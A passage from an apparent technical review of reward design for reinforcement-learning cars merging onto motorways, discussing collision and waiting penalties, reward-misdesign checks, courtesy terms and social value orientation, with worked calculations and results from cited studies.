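Here *x* is the distance the car has driven along the lane and *L* is the length of the lane. With *L* = 80 m, the penalty is close to zero at the start, 0.14 halfway along, 0.61 with 20 m left and 1 at the end. While the car is stopped, this penalty is applied five times a second. It doesn't increase with waiting time, so a car that stops near the start of the lane receives almost no penalty however long it stays there.

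Liu and colleagues give collisions a much larger weight than anything else. How much larger determines what a car stuck at the end of the lane should do. If a collision ends the episode and we ignore the other terms, their discount factor of 0.99 makes the total penalty for standing there about 40 times the waiting weight after ten seconds, and 100 times if the car never moves.

- If the collision weight is 10,000 times the waiting weight, waiting for ever is only as bad as a 1% chance of a crash. In traffic where every gap is riskier than that, the car never merges.
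- If it is 1,000 times the waiting weight, the car should accept a crash risk of up to 4% to avoid ten more seconds of waiting.
- If it is 50 times the waiting weight, waiting for ever is twice as bad as a certain crash. The car should force its way in whatever the risk, because the collision at least stops the penalties.

The ego car therefore won't merge if the waiting penalty is too small, and it cuts in and causes collisions if the penalty is too large. The right size depends on how long the car normally has to wait for a safe gap, so a penalty that works in light traffic may make it drive recklessly in a traffic jam.

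The penalty also affects cars that never stop. Driving the whole lane at 25 m/s adds a penalty of about 5 times the waiting weight, compared with about 0.2 times for moving over at the halfway point. This encourages the ego car to take an early gap even if a better one is coming up beside the second half of the lane.

Whether a car crawls or pushes in can depend on the algorithm used to train it as well as on the reward's penalty for waiting. Liu and colleagues trained cars with four standard learning algorithms, without the safety controller that is their main contribution, and tested each in 30 episodes per traffic density. The cars started at around 25 m/s, some of them on the motorway itself. In the heaviest traffic, the car trained with PPO had no collisions but averaged only 11 m/s. The SAC-Discrete car averaged 22 m/s and crashed in 10% of episodes, and the ACKTR car averaged 20 m/s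 and crashed in half. Thirty episodes are too few to show that the PPO car was safer than the SAC-Discrete car, but the gap in speed between them is large.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

Break-even calculations like these are part of a wider method for finding faults in a reward function before training a car with it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the others is a warning.

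1. Unsafe shaping: the reward function pays for a way of driving, such as staying midway between two cars, instead of an outcome, and the designer has no good argument that this is harmless.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward function gives it a lower score.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the reward function makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse, or the reverse.
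4. Loopholes: the trained car keeps doing something undesirable because it raises the score, such as driving in circles to collect rewards for progress.
5. Missing attributes: an outcome that matters has no term, like the other driver's braking in Schester's reward function.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome. In Liu and colleagues' reward function, for instance, a car that stops on the merging lane loses its speed reward and also pays for waiting.
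7. Trial and error: the designer adjusts the weights until the trained car does well in one setting, without knowing what they will do in others.
8. Incomplete description: a publication leaves out the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode.

Shaping is common because it makes learning faster. A car that receives a reward only at the end of a long drive has trouble learning which actions mattered. Knox and colleagues accept shaping if the designer keeps it separate from the true reward and uses a method that leaves the best policy unchanged. Otherwise a car may learn quickly but end up driving worse than it could have, without anyone noticing.

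To check risk tolerance, the designer picks a bad outcome *A*, a safe but unexciting outcome *B* and a good outcome *C*. The designer then finds the probability *p* at which the certain outcome *B* scores the same as a gamble between the other two:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

*G* is the total reward without discounting. For a merge, *A* is a collision, *B* a stop and *C* a successful merge, so *p* is the break-even probability from earlier. It is easier to judge as a number of successes per crash, *p*/(1 − *p*). Under Lin and colleagues' rewards, trying to merge breaks even with stopping at one success for every three crashes, and under Schester's at 100 successes per crash. At Schester's ratio, a commuter who merges twice a day would crash about every 50 days and still earn no less reward than by never merging. To tolerate only one crash in a million merges, Lin and colleagues would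 have to raise their collision penalty from 1 to about 1.5 million.

The penalty for stopping should also be realistic. A car that stops at the end of a motorway ramp may be hit from behind, whereas staying parked, which Knox and colleagues compare with driving, is safe. If one stop in a thousand led to a collision, the penalty for a stop should be at least a thousandth of the collision penalty. Lin and colleagues set it at half the collision penalty, which by the same reasoning would correspond to half of all stops leading to a collision.

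Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail, usually after writing to the authors. Their main findings were:

- At least 13 of the 19 reward functions contained shaping. Of the eight such papers that they examined in detail, none separated the shaping from the true reward.
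- Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.
- None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.
- All eight research teams that described how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.
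- Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward function, discount factor, time step and end of an episode.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the figure for drunk teenagers by multiplying the crash rate of young drivers by 37. One of the nine papers also concerned a racing game, where road safety isn't the aim. But a factor of 2,000 leaves room for large errors. Leaving out discounting also probably made the reward functions look better, since a car collects rewards for progress along the way and is penalized for a crash only at the end. The survey covers work published by about 2020, so it can't show how common these faults are in newer reward functions.

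One reason to keep collision penalties low is that a car crashes constantly at the start of training, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it may learn to stand still and never discover how to drive. Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but they object to lowering the penalty because that changes the definition of good driving. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training so that early crashes don't discourage the car from driving.

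### Why very large penalties make learning noisy

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue that no collision penalty can solve the problem by itself. Suppose an accident happens with probability *p* and gives a reward of −*r*, while every other episode gives a reward between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the average reward by *pr*. If *pr* is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that completes a few more manoeuvres can score higher than a careful one. To keep accidents as rare as *p*, the designer must therefore make *r* much larger than 1/*p*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have in mind a *p* of about one in a billion.

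A penalty of that size makes the total reward *R* vary enormously from one episode to the next. The variance is the average of *R*² minus the square of the average of *R*. Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the average of *R*², and the other episodes can only add to it. The average of *R* lies no further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*). This gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2$$

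where the approximation holds for small *p* and for *r* of at least 1/*p*.

If one episode in a million ends in an accident and the penalty is one million, the variance of an episode's reward is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000. The rest of the reward lies between −1 and 1. Measuring a policy's average reward to within about 0.1 would take 100 million episodes. At that accident rate, Lin and colleagues' entire training would most likely include no accidents.

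This noise carries over into training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse policy gradient, a method that makes an episode's actions more or less likely in proportion to the episode's total reward. Most updates would contain no accident, but the rare one that did would make whatever the car happened to be doing far less likely. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the total, but according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

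Schester's training runs have some of the symptoms. In the three-car scene, the running average of the reward peaked at about −98,000 per episode, so collisions far outweighed the 1,000 points for a merge. The best network appeared after 350,000 of 2.5 million episodes, and performance then became erratic. In the full scene, the network eventually learned to brake at the limit in every situation. But Schester did not compare different penalties, and attributes the constant braking to a local optimum that better network and training settings might avoid.

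The variance bound itself is correct, but the argument built on it has some weak points.

The crash penalty can be smaller when a safe merge earns almost as much reward as a risky one. If a reckless policy gains *b* per episode and raises the probability of a crash by *p*, any penalty above *b*/*p* deters it, so a smaller *b* lowers the penalty needed. This is one reason why Lin and colleagues could avoid collisions with a penalty of only 1.

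The size of the penalty also matters less to the noise than the formula suggests. In a single episode, the average effect of accidents is *pr* and the noise they cause is about *r*√*p*, so the ratio of the average to the noise is √*p*, whatever the value of *r*. A smaller penalty therefore wouldn't help a car learn how often it crashes, which is hard because crashes are rare. A large penalty does obscure smaller terms, such as those for comfort and courtesy, as it probably did in Schester's two-car tests.

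A designer can also start most simulated episodes in dangerous positions, as Schester did, so that crashes happen more often than on the road. If crashes become 1,000 times more common and each counts for a thousandth as much, their average effect stays the same and the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. But to set that weight correctly, the designer has to know how often the dangerous positions occur in real traffic. Penalties for following too closely can also teach a car about danger without a crash, though they are a form of shaping and can distort the policy.

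*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a system that uses vision-language models (networks trained on images and text), more directly challenges the idea that safety needs a huge penalty. It reports safe policies even with a collision penalty of zero, provided that the car receives no reward after a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* takes this as evidence that the other parts of the reward guide the car away from danger. But crashing still reduces the car's total reward. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a car that crashes loses all the reward it could have received afterwards, which could be as much as 100 points with a discount factor of 0.99. If a reward function consisted mostly of penalties, ending the episode at a collision would instead encourage crashing by sparing the car further penalties, as it does for the car stuck at the end of Liu and colleagues' merging lane.

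Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned policy chooses a target speed and a position across the road, and decides for each nearby car whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. A planner that doesn't learn looks for a path that fits these choices. To give way, it aims for the car to reach the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other car, and to go ahead, at least half a second before. It rejects any path that comes too close to another car, whatever reward the path would bring. Rewards then mainly affect the choice between comfortable and efficient ways of driving, and can stay small.

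They tried this on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and some must cross over. They call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because the software and data were proprietary, and they report no collision rates. The design's safety depends on how well the planner predicts the other cars.

### Setting the weights without trial and error

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term of the reward in money, as an alternative to adjusting weights by feel. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20 and a collision costs $20,000. Saving five seconds is then worth just under 3 cents, which justifies a crash risk of about one in 700,000. Under Lin and colleagues' rewards, the same five seconds justify a risk of almost one in five. These figures are only an example, and a serious injury would cost far more, but even rough prices can show that a weight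 is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Another approach is to ask people which of two drives they prefer and look for weights that agree with them. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measure this agreement with a number between −1 and 1:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only for the person. For example, a person might prefer a drive that ends in a merge to one that ends in a stop, and prefer either to one that ends in a collision. Lin and colleagues' rewards agree with this person on all three pairs, so the coefficient is 1. A reward function that scored the collision above the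 stop would agree on two pairs and disagree on one, for a coefficient of 0.33.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether this coefficient helps people design rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. All of them saw pairs of video clips, which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained with these six people's weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few people both averages are very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the work was slow even with its help.

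The second half of the study automates the search. The coefficient changes in jumps as pairs switch order, which gives a learning algorithm no direction to follow. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth approximation called Soft-TAC, which limits the influence of any comparison that the reward function gets badly wrong, so that a few mistaken labels don't distort the weights. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned weights landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual method of learning from preferences, but this difference could be due to chance.

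The driving test used *Gran Turismo 7*, a racing game, with 19 opponents. Soft-TAC learned one pair of weights for aggressive driving and another for timid driving from 118 comparisons between recorded races. The game's default reward function gives overtaking and avoiding collisions a weight of 0.5 each. The aggressive style had a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost zero for avoiding collisions, while the timid style had zero for overtaking and 2.4 for avoiding collisions. The aggressive cars collided and left the track more often than cars trained with the default reward, but they did not finish significantly higher. The timid cars had fewer collisions and finished further back.

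The result shows that changing two weights to reflect preferences can shift a driving policy in the intended direction. It gives no evidence about merging on public roads, where a collision weight near zero would be unacceptable for any driving style.

Comparisons between single drives also don't determine how much risk the car should accept. Anyone would rank a merge above a stop and a stop above a collision. Lin and colleagues' collision penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1.5 million both fit that ranking perfectly, so both get a coefficient of 1. Yet with a penalty of 1, it is worthwhile to try a merge that fails three times out of four, while with a penalty of 1.5 million, the merge must fail less than once in a million. To choose between the penalties, a designer would have to ask people about risks, for instance how small the chance of a crash must be before they would rather merge than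 stop.

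## Counting the cost to other drivers

Collisions, stops and delays all hurt the ego car. Merging can also inconvenience a human driver who has to brake, but the ego car has no incentive to avoid this unless the reward function includes it. Lin and colleagues added a small penalty for making the lag car brake. Other researchers have built the other driver's interests into the reward more fully, and some of their cars gave those interests so much weight that they failed to merge.

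### Why a self-interested car cuts in

Whether a self-interested car cuts in depends on how it predicts the human driver will respond. Suppose it could merge at 22 m/s, 8 m ahead of a human driving at 25 m/s. If it predicts that the human will hold that speed, it calculates a collision 2.7 seconds later and waits. If it predicts that the human will react after one second, the human needs to brake at only 0.9 m/s² to avoid the collision, so merging ahead looks safe and saves time.

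Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that makes this second kind of prediction. Earlier planners forecast where other cars would go and stayed out of their way, which made them defensive and hard for other drivers to read. The new planner works out how the human would respond to each plan the ego car might follow, and picks the plan that gives the ego car the highest reward after that response:

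$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

Here *x* is the current traffic situation, and *u*_R and *u*_H are the planned controls of the ego car (R for robot) and the human driver. The planner treats the human driver as also maximising a reward, *R*_H. To find that reward, Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain how people drove. *R*_H is a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the distance to lane boundaries and other cars, with weights learned from people driving in a simulator (Sadigh, 2020, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*).

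In a lane-change example by Sadigh and colleagues, the self-driving car merged ahead of a human driver because it predicted that the driver would brake. When it treated the driver as a moving obstacle, it merged behind. The planner also influenced drivers in ways that nobody had programmed. It blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car's actions influenced real people as planned.

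Researchers designed some of the cutting in deliberately. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, point out that Sadigh and colleagues penalized the self-driving car for the human's squared speed, so the car scored better by slowing the human down. But a car rewarded only for reaching its own goal faster can also increase its expected reward by cutting in, as long as it predicts that the human will brake.

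A policy can learn the same habit without an explicit model of the human if it trains among IDM drivers, which nearly always brake in time.

### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that the better a car predicts people, the more its behaviour depends on what its reward function asks for. They add a courtesy term to the ego car's cost function:

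$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

*C*_self covers the ego car's safety, speed, comfort and progress towards its goal. *C*_H is the human driver's cost, on the same four counts, if the ego car carries out its plan. *C*_H^alt is the lowest cost the human could have had in some reference situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between *C*_H and *C*_H^alt matters.

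A simpler formula would add the human's whole cost to the ego car's. The ego car would then be penalised for inconvenience it had not caused, such as a slow lorry ahead of the human, and might become too cautious. Sun and colleagues' formula also gives no bonus for making the human better off than in the reference situation. They base this on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

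They try three reference situations:

- the ego car isn't on the road at all;
- the ego car does whatever helps the human most;
- the ego car carries on as it was.

In an ordinary lane change, all three references give the same result, because the human keeps driving at the same speed. They differ when the cars' paths already cross. In one simulation, a human wanted to turn right into the path of an ego car going straight on. Under the first two references, the ego car slowed down and let the human go first. Under the third, the ego car went first, because the human would have had to wait anyway if the ego car had carried on.

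The same difference would matter on a taper ramp, where the ego car enters the motorway if it carries on. In the earlier worked example, the ego car arrives one second before a human who is driving 3 m/s faster, so the human has to slow down unless the ego car speeds up. The reward penalises the ego car for this slowing under the first reference but not under the third, however large λ is.

Sun and colleagues tested the weight λ on a simulated road at one-tenth scale, where the ego car knew the simulated human's cost function. In one lane change, both cars started at 0.85 m/s, or about 30 km/h at full scale. The self-interested car merged with a small gap and made the human brake. With a larger λ it left a wider gap, and with the largest it left enough room for the human to keep its speed. In another scene, both cars started at 0.9 m/s. The self-interested car accelerated and cut in, while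 the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. Sun and colleagues attribute the change of order to the human's higher speed. These are single runs, so they illustrate the effect of λ but don't show how often it changes which car goes first.

Courtesy to one driver can also mean getting in another's way. In one scenario on a two-way road, an obstacle blocked the ego car's lane, a human was approaching from the other direction, and a third car was following the ego car. With a high enough λ, the ego car backed up to stop the third car from pulling out in front of the human. The courtesy term covered only the human. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on a real road, and note that being courteous to many people at once is harder.

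They also tested whether people drive courteously. They took 153 lane changes to the left from recordings of Interstate 80, the motorway that Nishi and colleagues used. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of these lane changes, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used each function to plan the other 53. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the paths people had driven and left more room for the driver behind. An extra term normally improves the fit to the training data, so the 53 unseen lane changes are the better evidence.

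The comparison may still favor the courtesy term unfairly. The self-interested function had only one term for nearby cars, the sum of *e*^(−*d*) over their distances *d*. If the distances are in metres, a car 10 m away adds 0.00005, so the function gives almost no reason to keep a normal following distance. People may leave room for the driver behind partly for their own safety, and a more realistic safety term might explain some of that behavior.

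### Social value orientation

Another way to set the balance comes from social psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) expresses how much someone cares about other people's outcomes as an angle φ:

$$R = R_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi + R_{\text{others}}\sin\varphi$$

At 0° only the ego car's own reward counts, at 45° its reward and the others' reward count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. The angle is another way of writing a weight. Dividing the formula by cos φ shows that the others' reward counts tan φ times as much as the ego car's own.

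Suppose cutting in is worth 1.0 to the ego car and −0.8 to the human, while waiting is worth 0.5 to the ego car and 0 to the human. The weighted totals are:

| Angle | Cut in | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20° | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 32° | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 45° | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 90° | −0.80 | 0 |

The choice flips at about 32°, where the tangent of the angle equals the ego car's gain from cutting in divided by the harm to the human (0.5/0.8). This threshold depends on the situation. If the human had to brake harder, doubling the harm to 1.6, the choice would flip at 17°. If the ego car were near the end of its lane and waiting were worth only 0.1, it would flip at 48°. A car at 45°, which waits in the first case, would then cut in, so the same angle can produce different behavior on different ramps.

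Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, trained merging cars with this kind of reward. The ramp had a 75 m taper section followed by a 200 m parallel lane, beside a two-lane motorway with IDM traffic travelling at about 26 m/s. Half the drivers in the nearer lane were uncooperative during training and a quarter during testing. The ego car entered the ramp at 13 m/s. Ten times a second, it chose an acceleration between −3 and +3 m/s² or a lane change. The two parts of the reward were:

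$$U_{\text{own}} = \tfrac{1}{13}v - \tfrac{4}{13}\max(v - v_{\text{lead}},0)$$

$$U_{\text{others}} = \tfrac{15}{389}G - \tfrac{6}{13}D - \tfrac{8}{13}\max(v_{\text{lag}} - v,0)$$

The ego car's reward increases with its speed *v*, with a penalty if it is faster than the lead car. The surrounding drivers' reward increases with the size of the gap *G*, with penalties if the ego car enters at a distance *D* from the middle of the gap or more slowly than the lag car. *D* counts as zero if more than 40 m is free both ahead and behind. The reward for a collision is −20 at any angle.

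For example, suppose the ego car enters the middle of a 60 m gap at 24 m/s, the speed of the cars around it. With speeds in m/s and distances in metres, its own part of the reward is 1.8 and the others' part is 2.3, which gives a total of 2.9 at 45°. If it instead enters 15 m from the middle, just ahead of a lag car doing 27 m/s, the total falls to −3.3. At 0°, the self-interested setting, both merges score 1.8, so the reward does not favour the first.

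Poots tested each policy in 100 merges in medium traffic. Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. A conflict means at least one driver braked hard.

| Result in 100 merges | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Less than 10 s to collision with the lag car | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 10 s to collision with the lead car | 0 | 3 | 9 |
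| Badly placed in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average speed on merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

Poots's discussion gives the 45° car's two time-to-collision figures the other way round, but both are low.

The self-interested car created near misses mainly by merging in front of faster cars. It also merged at the lowest speed of the three, although it was rewarded for speed. Discounting may be the reason. At 21.4 m/s, with a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, waiting to gain speed is worthwhile only if the car can accelerate at more than 2.1 m/s². The other two cars also lost points for entering more slowly than the lag car, so they had a reason to speed up first.

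The car at 90° sometimes merged too fast and had to brake, because its reward ignored the lead car's speed. In four of its seven conflicts, the ego car was the one braking hard. Its poor placement is odd, since its reward penalizes distance from the middle, but the exemption for cars with 40 m free on both sides may partly explain it.

With 100 merges per policy, one collision against none doesn't show which car is safer, and even nine conflicts against two could be chance. The 45° car had no collisions in 300 merges across three traffic densities, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even in the heaviest traffic tested, the nearer lane had only one car every 3.6 seconds on average, compared with one every two seconds in Lin and colleagues' simulation. Traffic this light usually leaves a large gap nearby, which makes it easier to merge without disrupting other drivers.

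### When courtesy leads to refusal

Giving the other driver's interests all the weight can stop the ego car from merging at all. Bansal and colleagues tested this with real people. An ego car and a human-driven car started next to each other in adjacent lanes, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended after 100 or 200 m. The ego car's planner maximised a joint reward:

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha)R_H$$

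Bansal and colleagues call α the selfishness factor. Each car received a positive reward for every time step in its target lane, zero in the other lane and −10 for a collision.

The 19 participants with a driving licence drove with a keyboard and saw the road from above. Each made 18 attempts, and the program picked the ego car's selfishness factor at random each time. The next table gives the share of attempts in which a car failed to reach its lane. The angle is the SVO that gives the same balance between the two rewards as the selfishness factor.

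| Selfishness factor | Equivalent angle | Human failed | Ego car failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 76° | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 56° | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 34° | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 14° | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0° | 8.3% | 6.7% |

With a factor of 0, the ego car failed in more than half its attempts. It would start towards its target lane, then steer back. Its reward depended only on whether the human reached the right lane, so once the human had done so, both lanes were equally good for the ego car and the planner chose between them at random. Participants rated this car the least considerate, although it was the only one that gave their goal all the weight. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver also seems to act rationally.

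Giving the ego car's own goal a weight of 0.2 removed most of these failures. But in dense traffic, a car with a clear goal may also refuse to merge because merging into any gap would inconvenience someone. Suppose the only remaining gap is worth 1.0 to the ego car and −0.8 to the human, while stopping at the end of the ramp is worth −0.5 to the ego car. The car should refuse at any angle above 62°. If stopping were also worth −0.4 to the drivers behind it on the ramp, the threshold would rise to 75°. A courtesy term that counts only the lag car therefore overstates how considerate it is to refuse.

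The car with a factor of 0.6 had the fewest failures, and people who met it reached their lane significantly sooner than those who met the fully selfish car. Each factor had only about 54 attempts, so the ego car's failure rates of 2.1% and 6.7% represent roughly one and four failures, respectively.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of courtesy from that of better prediction. The planner modelled the human as maximising the same joint reward, so changing α changed both the ego car's reward and its prediction of the human's behaviour. When α was 1, the planner predicted that the human would work entirely towards the ego car's goal. Bansal and colleagues think this wrong prediction is probably why the selfish car did worse even at its own goal. To measure the effect of courtesy alone, researchers would have to vary the reward and keep the prediction the same.

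### Making room from the main road

Cars already on the motorway can also make a merge easier. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, trained a group of self-driving cars to make room for a human-driven car that was merging or leaving the motorway. A typical simulation had four self-driving cars and 18 human-driven ones, whose IDM drivers were set to be aggressive, moderate or conservative. The self-driving cars could communicate but did not share their actions or rewards.

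Each car's reward used an SVO angle to combine its own results with those of the cars around it, with closer cars counting for more. A second angle split the weight given to other cars between human-driven and self-driving ones. The reward also included a bonus when the merging car succeeded. A separate safety program replaced actions that it predicted would soon lead to a collision.

The cars learned to slow down only as much as the merge required. Among aggressive drivers, one car slowed down and held back the traffic behind it until the merging car was in the lane. Among moderate drivers, it slowed briefly to open a gap and then sped up again. Among conservative drivers, who made room on their own, it accelerated.

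Valiente and colleagues then repeated the test with only one altruistic car, while the other self-driving cars looked after themselves. The share of episodes with a crash rose sharply:

| Human drivers | All self-driving cars altruistic | One altruistic car |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Conservative | 0% | 2.3% |

This is discouraging for a road with few self-driving cars, where a courteous one would usually be alone. But Valiente and colleagues designed the scenes so that a safe merge required several cars to cooperate, and many real merges need only one driver to slow down a little. Their aggressive drivers were also unrealistic. They could accelerate at 7 m/s² and treated braking at 12 m/s² as comfortable, well above the 8 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues took as the physical limit.

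### Adapting to how much others value speed

How much a car should give way also depends on what the drivers around it want. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) varied this with a single weight. They simulated an ego car on a ramp and eight cars on a single-lane main road. Every car lost reward for deviating from 15 m/s, for accelerating or braking, for getting close to another car in its lane, and for reaching the merge point at nearly the same time as a car from the other road.

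The weight on the first of these terms sets how much keeping speed counts relative to keeping distance. With a weight of 1, a car that slows to 10 m/s loses 25 points per time step; with a weight of 0.1, it loses 2.5. Yan and colleagues call drivers with a high weight aggressive. They varied the weight for the eight surrounding cars and kept the ego car's weight fixed.

The policy was trained by meta-learning, which looks for a starting network that a few more training updates can adapt to a new situation. In each of three examples, the self-driving car merged into a different place. The four relevant cars were numbered 5 to 8 from front to back.

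- When cars 5 and 6 were aggressive, the ego car let both pass and merged ahead of car 7.
- When car 7 was aggressive too, it let three cars pass and merged ahead of car 8.
- When all four were aggressive, it merged behind car 8.

The self-driving car's position in the queue therefore changed even though its own reward weights stayed the same. The adapted policy had no collisions in 5,000 test episodes, while a policy first trained for a different mix of drivers and then adapted the same way had six. The ride was less smooth, with an average jerk of 0.64 m/s³ against 0.12 m/s³.

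The policy needed about ten updates to match one trained specifically for the new mix of drivers. Each update requires simulated driving, so a car could not adapt this way during a single merge. The surrounding cars were also copies of the same network with different weights, and they adapted together with the ego car, which human drivers on a real ramp would not do.

### Do people take advantage of courteous cars?

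Valiente and colleagues warn that human drivers could exploit cars that always give way, though they give no data. This is plausible because, as in the game of chicken, a driver who knows that the other car will yield does best by keeping speed. Drivers wouldn't need to know how the reward works, because a courtesy term can respond to what they do. In the invented example, a car at 25° cuts in when the harm to the human is 0.8 but waits when the harm is 1.6. If the human speeds up as the ego car approaches, merging ahead would force harder braking, so the estimated harm rises and the ego car waits. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, a slightly faster human was enough to make the courteous car merge behind. In Yan and colleagues' examples, too, the drivers who cared most about speed went first.

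But a courteous car doesn't always have to yield. Sun and colleagues' formula penalizes the ego car only for making the human worse off than in the reference situation. If the reference is that the ego car continues as it was, a human gains much less by speeding up to get ahead of a car already in front. A car that can infer whether a particular driver is likely to yield could also be more cautious only with those who won't.

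The results with real people are mildly encouraging. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the ego car reached its lane more often with a factor of 0.6 than when fully selfish, so being considerate didn't keep it from merging. At 0.2, both the car and the human failed more often than when the car was selfish, which looks more like poor coordination than the human exploiting the car. Valiente and colleagues found that altruism helped most among aggressive drivers, where the risk of exploitation should be greatest.

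But the drivers in these experiments had little chance to learn to exploit the car. Valiente and colleagues' simulated drivers followed fixed rules, so they could not learn that pushing in works. Bansal and colleagues' participants met the car up to 18 times, but its selfishness changed at random and nobody told them that a computer was driving. Commuters who meet the same recognisable cars every morning would have a much better chance to learn which ones give way.

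## Choosing the simulated drivers

A car in training learns which simulated drivers give way. With the same reward function, it can therefore learn either to wait or to cut in, depending on how those drivers behave.

The rewards are again those of Lin and colleagues (2019), where a merge is worth 1, a collision is worth −1, and a safe merge five seconds later is worth 0.61 now. In this example, each driver either makes room or doesn't, and the ego car collides if it merges ahead of one who doesn't. The table gives the average reward for three strategies.

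| Drivers who make room | Always merge ahead | Always wait | Merge ahead only of those who make room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

If all the simulated drivers brake to make room, the best policy is to merge ahead every time, and if none do, the best policy is to wait every time. When half make room, a car that can't tell the drivers apart waits for all of them. A car that can tell them apart does better in any mixed traffic than one that always merges ahead or always waits, but it can learn to tell them apart only if it meets both kinds in training and they move differently before the merge.

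The example is harsher than a real ramp, where the ego car can often back out if the other driver doesn't slow down.

### How often real drivers make room

In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted how often drivers let a merging car in at a congested ramp in China. They used about 95 minutes of video from INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recordings. For each merge, they compared the order of the cars when the merging car's left front wheel crossed the lane boundary with the order when its middle reached the boundary. They called the merge rude if a driver who had been behind the merging car passed it between those two moments, and courteous otherwise.

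Of the 1,077 merges found, 789 were courteous and 288 were rude, so the merging driver kept his place in 73% of them. The share of drivers who made room is different, because every rude merge also ended with a driver letting the car in. If exactly one driver pushed past in each rude merge, 1,077 of 1,365 drivers made room, or 79%. If more than one pushed past in any of them, the share was lower.

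In the rude events, the passing driver kept a nearly constant speed. The merging driver slowed down, drove along the lane boundary until the other car had passed, and then accelerated into the lane. This took 27.5 m of road on average, compared with 18.4 m in courteous events. Rude events were more common near the end of the ramp. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging drivers become more insistent there, which may provoke others to compete with them.

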